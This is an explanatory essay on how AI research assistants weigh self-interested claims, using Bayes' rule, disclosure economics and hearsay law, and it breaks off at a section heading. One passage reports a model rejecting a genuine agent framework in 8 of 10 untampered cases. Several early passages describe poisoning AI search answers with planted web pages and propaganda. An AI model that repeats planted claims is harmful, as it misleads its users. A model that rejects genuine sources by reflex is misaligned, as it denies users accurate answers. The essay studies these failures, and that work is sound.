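# How AI research assistants should weigh self-interested statements from anonymous or involved parties

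## What is a self-interested statement, and why must an AI research assistant weigh it?

A self-interested statement is one that benefits its speaker if other people believe it. Examples include a company's denial of wrongdoing, a competitor's accusation against that company, and an employee's account that blames a superior. Some of these statements are true. An AI research assistant is a language model that searches for documents, reads them and writes an answer with sources. It constantly encounters self-interested statements because the people who publish most about a disputed matter tend to have a stake in it. The assistant must decide how much its answer should rely on such statements and what to tell the user about who made them. Judges and newspaper editors have long faced the same problem.

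In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, ran a small test of how AI assistants handle self-interested claims. He spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website, titled "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs", and ranked himself first. The page credited him with eating 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that does not exist, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews summaries at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Some of the chatbots noted that the page might be a joke. According to Germain's account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), he then vouched for the page by adding the words "this is not satire", and for a while the chatbots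 seemed to take it more seriously.

One stunt is little evidence of how often this happens, and this subject was easy to plant a false claim about because hardly anyone had searched for hot-dog-eating journalists or written a page that contradicted Germain's. Claude's better result is also hard to interpret, since Gizmodo acknowledges that Claude may only have been slower to pick up the page. After other people wrote about the trick, Google's AI Overview stopped naming any journalist, and ChatGPT, when pressed, traced the claim to a single misleading or humorous source.

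A larger experiment shows more clearly when the trick works. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, invented a concept with no trace on the web, published articles about it on nine platforms, and asked ten AI-search products about it. Eight cited the articles within seven days. But in a related comparison, articles on a self-hosted site, which is closer to what Germain used, went uncited for a week even after 40 posts. After a product had first cited the planted articles, distinctive phrases from them appeared in 32.2% of later answers about the invented concept, but in only 3.5% of answers on an opinion topic that many other people had already discussed. A self-interested speaker seems to have most influence where few others speak, as is usually the case when somebody makes a new accusation against a particular firm.

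Ordinary marketing raises the same problem. In Scientific American's podcast interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain mentions a study of searches for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) counted the links in answers to 651 queries between June and September 2026 and found that 64% of ChatGPT's citations led to providers' own websites. For Gemini, 83% led to third-party sites, with Reddit alone accounting for 13%. Citing third-party sites creates a different problem, because it can be less clear who is speaking there than on a company's own website.

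### How the speaker disappears from the answer

An assistant that answers from the web first turns the user's question into search queries. A search engine returns candidate pages, and a ranking component keeps some of them. Software copies text from those pages into the model's context, which is the text available to the model while it writes. The model composes an answer from that text and attaches links. Many assistants repeat these steps several times if the first results fall short.

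*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes each search result an LLM search agent receives as a web address, a title, a snippet (the short summary under the title) and, when available, the text of the page. No field identifies the speaker or what the speaker stands to gain, so the model has to infer both from the address and the wording. For about 30% of the ordinary results that Chen and colleagues collected, the model had only the snippet and not the page text, because paywalls and blocks on automated reading prevented access to the page.

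Information about the speaker can be lost at any of these steps. The ranking component may keep a news item and discard the forum post it copied, so an unknown person's claim reaches the model under a newspaper's name. Text extraction may omit the byline or the label that marks an article as sponsored. When writing, the model can easily shorten "a former employee says the firm lied" to "the firm lied", followed by a link.

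Chatbots sometimes credit a claim to the wrong source. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions based on state propaganda to six chatbots. One question concerned Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI credited the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such report. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI's warning that it could find no official confirmation came in the sixth paragraph of its answer, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

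The same test also showed that a chatbot can preserve information about where a claim came from. When the researchers asked how many people had signed an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, and that nobody had publicly audited them. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

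Weighing self-interested statements matters more than it used to, because readers now do less of it themselves. Someone who lands on a web page whose author ranks himself first will think "maybe he's biased", as Germain put it to Scientific American. An AI answer can repeat the ranking without naming the author. In On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, a radio broadcast from May 2026, Germain said something like 60% of searches begin and end on Google, and Google's head of search said AI Mode, the company's chatbot-style search, has more than a billion monthly users. If the assistant doesn't identify the speaker, most of those readers will probably never find out who it was.

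Google has responded by adding attempts to manipulate generative AI responses to its definition of search spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* dates the new wording to 15 May 2026. Ticong's *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (2026) reports that the company calls this a clarification of rules it already enforced. Such rules can catch planted pages, but they do nothing about a spokesperson's denial or a competitor's complaint, which are legitimate to publish and may still be false.

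### Interested, involved, anonymous

An *interested party* is a speaker who gains or loses depending on whether others believe the statement. The gain can be money, a job, a reputation, a lighter sentence or the pleasure of revenge. Interest depends on the particular statement, unlike credibility in the usual sense, which describes the source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) explains that credibility researchers distinguish presumed credibility, which rests on general assumptions about a source, from reputed credibility, which rests on what third parties report about it. A respected newspaper has both kinds of credibility but is still an interested party in a story about its own owner.

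An *involved party* took part in the disputed events, so they usually have both knowledge and an interest. Someone can also have an interest without knowledge. For example, a competitor has an interest in a rival's scandal but may know nothing about it.

An *anonymous source* is a speaker whose name the reader does not learn. A newspaper editor may know who the speaker is and withhold the name, but on a forum, often nobody knows. A careful answer specifies which case applies.

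An *accusation* is a statement that somebody did something wrong. A *bare denial* only says no, such as "these claims are false". A *specific denial* adds details that a journalist or an assistant can check, such as that the server held only test data and that a named outside auditor examined it on 4 March. The speaker may have made up the details, but a liar runs more risk by offering details that can be checked.

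An interest gives a speaker a reason to mislead, by leaving things out as much as by lying. An assistant still needs statements from interested parties, because neutral people usually did not witness the events. If someone deleted files inside a company, the people who know about it are those who had access to the files, and nearly all of them have a job, a friend or a legal position to protect. Interested parties may also be telling the truth. An innocent firm has every reason to deny an accusation, and a competitor may be right about a rival.

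Trusting whoever is best placed to know also fails, even when a company is stating how many people work for it. Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, describes how a ProPublica team came across the website of a real registered company during an investigation. The site advertised more than 850 employees and 28 million barrels of oil storage across six hubs, and Elliott briefly feared the team had overlooked a major business. The website was fictional, and Google's AI answers had added to the confusion.

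Language models sometimes accept false claims and sometimes reject true ones. In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended what the planted pages promoted. But in a side test on add-on skills for AI agents, it rejected OpenClaw, a genuine agent framework, in 8 of 10 cases where the researchers had planted nothing. Its perfect record in the main experiment may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to reject claims. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated skills in 17 of 18 cases.

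### Reporting, believing and acting

It helps to distinguish between reporting a statement, believing it, and acting on it. "The spokesperson denied the leak" is a true report if the spokesperson denied it, even if the data did leak. Believing the denial means believing that the data did not leak. How to act depends on both what one believes and how much harm a mistake would do. A customer who thinks a leak is unlikely may still sensibly change a password, since that takes only a minute, while a newspaper that thinks the leak is likely may hold back from naming the person responsible.

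Studies of AI search do not all measure the same thing. Liu and colleagues counted citations and the reappearance of planted phrases, but an answer can contain both and still reject the claim. Chen and colleagues counted what they call endorsement, where an answer presents planted content as a claim, recommendation or action the user can trust. The endorsement rate across 13 models ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The eight products that cited an invented concept therefore did not necessarily endorse it.

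The user is often the one who acts, and may have only the assistant's answer to go on. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to pose as a professional football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

### The case of Firm H

In an invented case, an anonymous forum user who claims to be a former engineer at Firm H says that the firm hid a data leak. The firm's spokesperson denies it without elaborating. A security manager at the firm admits in an email to deleting logs (computer records of who did what and when) and says that the chief executive ordered it. A competitor's blog and two news sites repeat the forum post. A user then asks an AI research assistant whether Firm H hid a data leak.

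Nobody knows who the forum poster is. A real former engineer might know exactly what happened but might also bear a grudge, and someone who never worked there could have written the same post. The spokesperson has an obvious interest and may know only what managers passed on. The denial contains no details to check.

The email is the most informative item but also the most awkward, because the manager who wrote it is an involved party. The admission damages the manager, and people seldom confess to destroying records without some reason to think it true. But the remark about the chief executive shifts blame upward, which is what a manager in trouble would want. An assistant therefore has to weigh interest separately for each statement instead of giving both the same credit. Even the admission establishes less than it first appears to, since companies also delete logs for routine reasons,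 and a deletion does not by itself establish that there was a leak to hide.

The competitor gains if customers leave Firm H, and nothing suggests that it knows anything about the firm's servers. The two news sites have no evident stake, but they only repeat the post and show no knowledge of their own. An assistant that searches for the story will find the accusation on four pages, all of which trace back to one anonymous person.

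## How much should a motive to mislead change belief?

An assistant can use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to work out how far a statement should move its belief in a claim. The rule is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% probability is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The rule is then:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

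The *likelihood ratio* is the probability that the party would make the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

### The sums for Firm H

Suppose that before reading anything, the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that Firm H hid a data leak. This figure and the others for Firm H are invented, and nobody should expect an assistant to know them precisely, but they show which facts about a speaker matter and which hardly do.

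Suppose a firm in the spokesperson's position would deny the accusation 95% of the time if it had hidden a leak and 99% of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by 0.96 gives odds of 0.24, or a probability of about 19%. The denial lowers the probability that the firm hid a leak by less than one percentage point.

The accusation changes the probability more. Suppose a post like the one on the forum would appear 30% of the time if Firm H hid a leak and 3% of the time if it did not. The post is then 10 times as likely if the firm hid a leak, so it raises the probability of a hidden leak from 20% to about 71%. If the poster has a grudge that raises the chance of a false accusation from 3% to 10%, the post is only 3 times as likely if the firm hid a leak, and the probability rises from 20% to about 43%.

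The grudge weakened the accusation because it made a false one more likely. A motive to mislead should affect belief through the chance that the speaker would say the same thing if it were false. But a grudge can also drive people to reveal damaging truths they would otherwise have kept to themselves. If resentment doubled the chance of a true accusation to 60%, the ratio of that chance to the chance of a false accusation would be 6, and the probability that the accusation is true would be 60%. A motive that raised both chances in the same proportion would not change that probability.

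The two statements in the security manager's email need separate calculations. Few people would falsely admit to deleting logs, since they could lose their job, so a likelihood ratio of 50 seems reasonable. Courts treat such damaging statements specially for much the same reason. If the assistant had put the chance of the deletion at 20%, the admission raises it to about 93%. The manager's claim that the chief executive ordered the deletion is much weaker evidence, because it shifts the blame. A manager might make that claim 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. That gives a ratio of 1.5, which would raise a starting probability of 20% to only 27%.

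An assistant can be nearly certain that the logs were deleted and still doubt that the firm is hiding a leak. Suppose that firms hiding a leak delete their logs 60% of the time, and other firms do so 10% of the time for ordinary reasons. The email then raises the probability of a hidden leak from 20% to about 56%, well short of the 93% probability that the logs were deleted. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar real dispute, in which four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children. The employees said Meta had deleted evidence. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors. An outsider who became certain that the deletions happened would still have to judge whether Meta made them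 to hide evidence, to protect privacy, or for some other reason.

### What a denial is worth

A denial is evidence of guilt only if guilty firms deny more often than innocent ones, and there is usually no reason to think they do. People often count a denial against a firm because a guilty firm would deny everything, which is true but doesn't show that an innocent firm would deny less often. Distrusting the spokesperson completely means treating a denial as equally likely whether the firm is guilty or innocent. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at its initial 20%.

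With the same figures, a failure to deny would be far more informative than the denial was. Firms that hid a leak fail to deny it 5% of the time and innocent firms 1% of the time, a ratio of 5, which would raise the probability that the firm hid a leak from 20% to about 56%. A denial changes the estimate little because nearly all firms issue one, whether or not they hid a leak.

A specific denial is stronger evidence than a vague one. Suppose Firm H had named an auditor who examined the server. An innocent firm could perhaps offer such details half the time, while a guilty firm might risk inventing them only 10% of the time, because one call to the auditor could expose the lie and make matters worse. The likelihood ratio is 0.2, so the probability of a hidden leak falls from 20% to about 5%, even before anyone calls the auditor.

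That calculation depends on somebody being likely to check the details. If nobody will, a guilty firm can invent them as easily as an innocent one can report them, and the ratio moves back towards 1. For example, the fictional website that briefly worried Elliott's team at ProPublica was full of exact figures.

Police interrogators rely on the same risk of exposure. Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, point out that guilty suspects can't fit a lie to evidence they don't know about, which is why the police withhold it. For the same reason, a detailed denial counts for more if the firm issued it before its accusers published their evidence.

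### Speakers nobody can identify

If the speaker is unknown, the assistant has to average over the people who might be speaking. For the Firm H post, the average might look like this.

| Possible author of the post | Chance of such a post if Firm H hid a leak | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who saw what happened | 21% | 1% | 21 |
| Former employee with a grudge and no knowledge | 6% | 6% | 1 |
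| Someone who never worked there | 3% | 3% | 1 |
| Unknown author | 30% | 10% | 3 |

The ratio in the bottom row is the total of one column of chances divided by the total of the other. Averaging the three ratios would give the wrong answer. If an editor established that the author was the engineer, the ratio would be 21 and the probability about 84%. If the author turned out never to have worked at Firm H, the post would provide no evidence and the probability would return to 20%. The anonymous post gives 43%, which is too low if the author is an honest engineer and too high if the author is anyone else.

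Seidmann and Stein describe the same effect in the market for used cars. Sellers know whether their cars are good, but most cannot prove it, so buyers refuse to pay more than the average price. Owners of the best cars then keep them, the average quality drops, the price falls, and owners of the next-best cars withdraw too. Something similar could happen on a forum that readers distrust. An engineer with real evidence may decide that posting there is pointless and take the evidence to a journalist who can verify it.

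Anonymity also changes who speaks, since it makes both lying and telling a dangerous truth less risky. Suppose the forum required real names. The engineer, fearing a lawsuit, might post a true accusation only 3% of the time and never a false one, while the other two groups together might accuse the firm 0.5% of the time whatever the truth. A named accusation would then have a ratio of 7 (3.5% to 0.5%) and raise the probability of guilt from 20% to about 64%, which is higher than the anonymous post raised it. But a named accusation would appear only 3.5% of the time even if Firm H were guilty.

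In other settings, a rule requiring names would make accusations less reliable. If every engineer were too afraid to accuse the firm openly but a competitor was not, named accusations would come mainly from people who knew nothing. Technology companies may be closer to this case. According to Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, scientists at these companies generally work under extensive non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Anonymity probably helps where insiders have much to lose and outsiders have little to gain by making false accusations, but it probably does harm on a site where businesses compete for customers and anyone can open an account.

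### Why copies do not add up

Under Bayes' rule, an assistant can multiply likelihood ratios only if the statements are independent, meaning that one speaker's words don't depend on another's once we know whether the claim is true. An assistant that finds the accusation against Firm H on the forum and on two news sites might give each page a ratio of 3. The product, 27, would raise the probability from 20% to about 87%, and adding the competitor's blog as a fourth page would raise it to 95%. The right answer is still 43%, because the news sites and the competitor would have copied the post just as readily if it were false, so each copy has a ratio of 1 given that the post exists.

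A copy adds evidence if the copier would have dropped the story on finding a problem with it. Suppose one of the news sites telephoned former staff before publishing, and would publish 60% of the time if the accusation was true and 40% of the time if it was false. Its decision to publish would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise the probability that the accusation is true from 43% to about 53%. The assistant has to find out what each site did, because it can't infer this from the number of pages.

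### When talk is cheap and when silence is telling

So far we have assumed how likely a speaker is to lie. Economists have tried to derive this likelihood from what the speaker wants. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this theory into two families. In "cheap talk" models, a speaker can say anything without penalty. In "verifiable disclosure" models, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom introduced in separate papers in 1981, a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it.

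The founding work on cheap talk is *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its model, a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Crawford and Sobel showed that when the two sides want different things, the sender in equilibrium never reports the exact truth, only which of several ranges it falls in. The message can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

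In a simple version, a leak's severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and only the firm knows the true figure. The public wants an accurate estimate, while the firm wants the public's estimate to be 0.1 below the truth. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the public's estimate and the one that side wants. The firm can't credibly announce an exact number, because the public would assume the number was too low and adjust it upward, and the firm would then subtract more.

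It can, however, credibly choose between two words. It says "minor" when the severity is below 0.7 and "serious" when it is above, and the public responds with estimates of 0.35 and 0.85, the midpoints of the two ranges. At a severity of exactly 0.7, the firm would like the public to estimate 0.6. Since 0.35 and 0.85 are equally far from 0.6, it gains nothing by using the wrong word. If the firm wanted the estimate 0.25 or more below the truth, nothing it said would convey any information.

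A firm accused of hiding a leak wants people to think it is innocent whether or not it is, so its interests hardly overlap with the public's. The model therefore gives the same result as the earlier calculation, in which a bare denial was worth almost nothing as evidence. But the model assumes that lying has no consequences for the sender, and companies can face fines, lawsuits and lost customers if someone exposes a lie. It also assumes that the receiver knows what the sender wants. If an AI answer leaves out who made a statement, the reader doesn't know this and can't judge how much to discount the statement.

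In disclosure models, people can infer bad news from silence. Imagine ten firms, each with a different security score from 1 to 10, assigned by an auditor. A firm can publish its score or keep it private, but can't change it. If all ten kept quiet, the public would assume an average score of 5.5 for each, so the firms with scores from 6 to 10 would gain by publishing. The remaining firms would then average 3, so those with 4 and 5 would publish. That would leave an average of 2, so the firm with 3 would publish, and then the firm with 2. Only the worst firm would have nothing to gain from publishing, and everyone could work out why it was silent. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers assume that whatever a salesman withholds about a product is unfavourable.

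This reasoning fails easily. It requires the public to know that every firm has a score, because if some firms never hired an auditor, a firm with a bad score can keep quiet and pass for one of them. Firms must also have no other reason to withhold a score, but in practice lawyers may forbid publication or the report may contain customers' private data. Finally, someone has to notice that a firm hasn't published.

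These conditions help show when the missing details in Firm H's denial should start to count against it. On the day of the accusation, even an innocent firm may have had no time to collect details, so the figure of 19% is about right. After a month, an innocent firm could often have published something. On the earlier assumptions, an innocent firm gives a specific denial 50% of the time, a bare one 49% and none 1%, while a guilty firm gives a specific denial 10% of the time, a bare one 85% and none 5%. A bare denial is now about 1.7 times as likely from a guilty firm as from an innocent one (85 to 49), which raises the probability of a hidden leak from 20% to about 30%. This increase comes from the absence of details the firm could have given, and the denial itself is still worth nothing as evidence.

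Seidmann and Stein used similar reasoning to defend the right to silence in criminal cases. They argue that the right also helps innocent suspects. Without it, jurors could treat silence as a sign of guilt, so guilty suspects would tell the same story as innocent ones. Jurors would know this and discount every denial that lacked other support, including the true ones. A guilty suspect who can safely stay silent has less reason to lie, so jurors can put more trust in the denials they hear. Seidmann and Stein were replying to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who had argued that only the guilty benefit from the right because innocent suspects want to speak. They say his argument overlooks what guilty suspects would do without it.

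A denial can be much stronger evidence of innocence when fewer guilty suspects lie. If guilty suspects denied the charge 30% of the time instead of 95%, while innocent suspects still denied it 99% of the time, a bare denial would be about 0.3 times as likely from a guilty suspect as from an innocent one. It would lower the probability of guilt from 20% to 7%. This works only if jurors ignore silence, even though silence has become strong evidence of guilt. If jurors treated it as evidence, guilty suspects would go back to lying.

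In Seidmann and Stein's model, the right to silence helps innocent suspects only when the evidence is moderately strong, because they need no help when it is weak and guilty suspects confess anyway when it is overwhelming. The model also assumes that innocent suspects always talk and that jurors obey the instruction to ignore silence. Seidmann and Stein concede that some innocent people stay quiet, for example to protect someone they love. In *The Effects of a Right to Silence* (2005), Seidmann presents a later version of the model and reports that the best available data contradict competing models but not his own.

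Readers tend to take a company's "no comment" as a bad sign, so even a guilty company has a strong reason to issue a denial. This is partly why corporate denials are such weak evidence of innocence.

### How large is the discount in practice?

The effect of a motive to mislead is easier to measure in medical research than in the statements of accused firms, because thousands of medical studies record who paid for them and what they found. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a systematic review of 75 papers, compared drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable efficacy results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

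A factor of 1.27 doesn't by itself determine how much to discount a sponsored study. Suppose half of all drugs work, and independent studies come out favourable for 60% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. A favourable independent study then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If sponsorship multiplied both percentages by 1.27, the ratio would still be 3 and no discount would be due. If the same overall increase came entirely from drugs that don't work, the percentage of them with favourable studies would rise from 20% to about 42%, and the ratio would fall to about 1.4. As with the forum poster's grudge, the discount depends on how much likelier the sponsor's money makes a false result.

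The comparison could also be misleading if manufacturers simply pay for trials of better drugs, as they might. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other under different funders. The drug company Wyeth sold the antidepressant Effexor, whose main rival was Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs studied, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial.

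Oostrom traces most of this gap to which trials were published. Trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, and adding unpublished trials to the data shrank the effect. The aspects of trial design that Oostrom could observe explained little. So sponsors misled readers mostly by leaving things out, as a disclosure model would predict when readers can't see that something is missing. In 2005, leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, which lets readers see that an unpublished trial exists. The sponsorship effect was smaller afterwards, though other norms about openness changed at the same time.

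The size of the bias varies a lot with how much freedom researchers have. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, combined medical meta-studies from 1998 to 2023. The odds of a significant result were 22.4 times higher with industry sponsorship among observational studies, which leave researchers many choices about data and method. The gap was much smaller among randomised trials.

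Self-interest doesn't always bias results in the expected direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that independent animal studies of these cholesterol drugs found larger effects than industry-sponsored ones. One plausible reason is that a company wants to know whether a drug works before paying for human trials. Oostrom puts the average cost of a late-stage trial at $35 million.

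Barrios and colleagues also showed economists and members of the US public a research finding, then revealed a conflict of interest and asked how it changed their view. Trust fell by 28% on average. Using a model of how readers update their beliefs, they estimate that a paper with a conflict has 61% of the value of an otherwise identical paper without one. The size of the payment made surprisingly little difference. A $10,000 consulting fee cut trust by 37% and a $1 million fee by 44%. Trust fell further, by 52%, when a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the paper. Oostrom's findings suggest that readers were right to worry about this, since a company that can review a paper may be able to stop or soften it.

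Readers can discount a claim for a conflict of interest only if they know about the conflict. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, searching public records for recent funding, collaboration or employment that linked the authors to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. About 49% of the papers had a tie that the journal's disclosure rules covered, but only 20% showed any link to industry in the published text. A declaration of no competing interests, which is a kind of bare denial, was weak evidence that no tie existed, since 42% of the 227 papers whose authors made one had such a tie, compared with 49% of all the papers.

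Those figures probably understate the problem. When Bak-Coleman and West's team checked journal editors' CVs, they found that only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors appeared in public records. But a tie to industry doesn't prove bias. Papers with such ties were concentrated in research on why users share misinformation and were scarce in research on how platforms work, but companies may have picked researchers who already preferred the first topic. An assistant that reads "no competing interests" should still treat funding as an open question, and it shouldn't treat an undisclosed grant as proof that a finding is wrong.

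### Is this an ad hominem fallacy?

Logic textbooks warn against the *ad hominem* fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of who makes it. On the usual view, this warning applies to arguments but not to testimony, so it doesn't rule out discounting testimony because of the speaker's motive. An argument gives the listener reasons to examine, and those reasons are equally good whoever offers them. Testimony asks the listener to accept something on the speaker's word, so the speaker's knowledge and honesty are the evidence.

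Suppose a competitor of Firm H publishes a method that lets anyone confirm that Firm H's customer records are circulating online. The competitor's motive is irrelevant to whether the method works, so the assistant should look at the method or at the results others got from it. If the competitor instead writes that insiders have confirmed the leak, readers have only the competitor's word for it, and its wish to win Firm H's customers becomes a good reason for doubt.

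Many statements, including scientific papers, combine an argument with claims that readers must take on trust. Readers of a paper rely on the authors' account of what happened in the laboratory and can't see the analyses they chose not to report. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues give an example from research at Meta. In one study of well-being, the company's researchers counted a benefit as significant if its p-value (the chance of a result at least as large if there were no real effect) was below 0.1. A collaboration on the 2020 US election corrected its results for the number of comparisons. It found 2.6% fewer votes for Trump among people who left the platform and classed the result as not significant, though its corrected p-value of 0.076 was below the threshold used in the well-being study. Either standard is defensible on its own, and a reader who saw only one of the papers would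 find nothing wrong with it.

Cochrane's review suggests that this difficulty is common. On the standard checklist for bias, the sponsored studies looked no worse than the others, and they reported proper blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment) more often. They still favoured the sponsor in ways the checklist couldn't explain. An assistant that judged each study only on its visible merits would miss this, so it is reasonable to discount interested claims somewhat, even when the speaker offers an argument. The discount should shrink as more of the work can be inspected.

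The objection identifies a real danger that people will apply the discount unevenly. Barrios and colleagues found that economists who study competition between firms were more forgiving than financial economists when an expert witness wrote about antitrust, and harsher when a financial consultant wrote about trading. Both groups had doctorates in economics, so a difference in general training can't explain the pattern. Barrios and colleagues suspect that researchers admit bias in others more readily than in close colleagues.

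## How do courts treat statements by people with something to gain or lose?

A court can make an interested speaker answer questions under oath, and it can keep a statement from the people who will decide the case. An AI research assistant can do neither. Judges and lawmakers in the United States and in England and Wales have written detailed rules on when to use these powers, and some of their reasoning also helps a reader who lacks them.

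### Hearsay and cross-examination

*Hearsay* is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. If a customer sued Firm H and offered the forum post to prove that the firm hid a leak, the post would be hearsay. The post wouldn't be hearsay if the customer offered it only to prove that managers who read it knew about the accusation, because they would know about it whether or not the poster was right.

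US courts generally exclude hearsay. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court named four dangers in relying on it: the speaker may be lying, may have misperceived the events, may remember them wrongly, or may have used words the listener misunderstood. The security manager who claimed that the chief executive ordered the deletion might have invented the order, misheard it, confused it with an order about another server, or written "ordered" to describe a general instruction to free up disk space.

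A witness in court swears an oath, and the jurors can watch how the witness behaves. But the Supreme Court considers cross-examination, in which the opposing lawyer questions the witness, the most important protection. A lawyer could ask the manager when the chief executive gave the order, in what words, and who else heard it. An invented conversation is hard to keep consistent under such questions, and an honest mistake about the server would probably come out too.

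A recent change in US law relies on this confidence in cross-examination. Federal jurors could previously treat a witness's earlier, contradictory statement as proof only if the witness had made it under oath in a formal proceeding. Otherwise they could use it only to decide whether to believe the witness. Chief Justice Roberts (2026) sent Congress an amendment, effective 1 December 2026, that lets jurors treat any earlier, contradictory statement as proof if the witness testifies and can be cross-examined about it. Judge Jesse Furman (2025), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, recalls the drafters' original view that the dangers of hearsay are "largely nonexistent" when the speaker is in court to explain the contradiction.

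Lawyers distinguish *admissibility*, which is whether the judge lets the jury hear a statement, from *weight*, which is how much the jury relies on it. In *United States v. Lozado* (2015), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted that a judge can admit a hearsay statement without concluding that it is true. According to a 2010 committee note in the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge looking for corroboration of a hearsay confession shouldn't consider whether the witness who reports it is honest, because the jury decides that.

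### Statements against interest

US courts make exceptions for hearsay that seems more reliable than most. One exception, Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3), lets a court admit a *statement against interest* if the person who made it (the *declarant*) is unavailable as a witness. Declarants are unavailable if they are dead or too ill to testify, can't be brought to court, defy an order to testify, testify that they don't remember, or have a legal privilege not to answer. A party that made the declarant unavailable to prevent the testimony can't use the exception. The drafters preferred testimony in person, but they would accept good hearsay rather than lose the evidence altogether.

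The statement must also have been so damaging that a reasonable person in the declarant's position would have made it only if they believed it was true. This test mainly guards against lying. A statement that passes can easily be false, because even an honest declarant may have misperceived or misremembered what happened.

The exception applies only if the statement threatens the declarant's money or property, weakens a legal claim the declarant has against somebody else, or exposes the declarant to civil or criminal liability. Embarrassment alone isn't enough. The older common law recognised only damage to money or property, and the federal rule of 1975 extended the exception to criminal liability.

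In criminal cases, a party that offers a statement exposing the declarant to prosecution must also point to corroborating circumstances that clearly indicate its trustworthiness. A survey of federal cases on the legal database vLex lists what judges have looked at:

- whether the declarant could still face prosecution
- whether the declarant had a reason to lie
- whether the declarant repeated the story consistently
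- who heard it
- how close the declarant was to the accused
- how strong the independent evidence is.

Until December 2024, courts disagreed about how to judge whether a statement that incriminated its speaker was trustworthy enough to admit. Most considered independent evidence, but some looked only at the circumstances in which the person spoke. *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, as amended in the Federal Rules of Evidence, now requires judges to consider both. If a third person has confessed to the crime, for example, the judge must consider the timing and likely motives of the confession, any evidence that places that person near the scene, and any evidence that contradicts the confession. Independent evidence doesn't necessarily decide the question.

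A memo in the Colorado Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence's *Agenda* (2025) traces the narrower approach to a constitutional ruling, *Idaho v. Wright* (1990), in which the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a hearsay statement was reliable using only the circumstances in which it was made. The Court worried that an unreliable statement could otherwise be admitted because other evidence supported it. It abandoned this constitutional test in 2004, but Colorado's highest court had already adopted the restriction in 1998, and in October 2024 it was still unclear whether prosecutors there had to follow it. The memo lists 29 states and the District of Columbia that allowed independent evidence.

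The Court's worry in *Wright* still matters even though the restriction has gone. Suppose a backup shows that somebody wiped Firm H's logs on 3 March, the date the manager gave. The backup supports the manager's admission but adds very little support for the claim about the chief executive, because a manager who acted alone would also know the date. Confirming one part of the email therefore gives an assistant little reason to trust the rest.

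### How the Supreme Court split a confession

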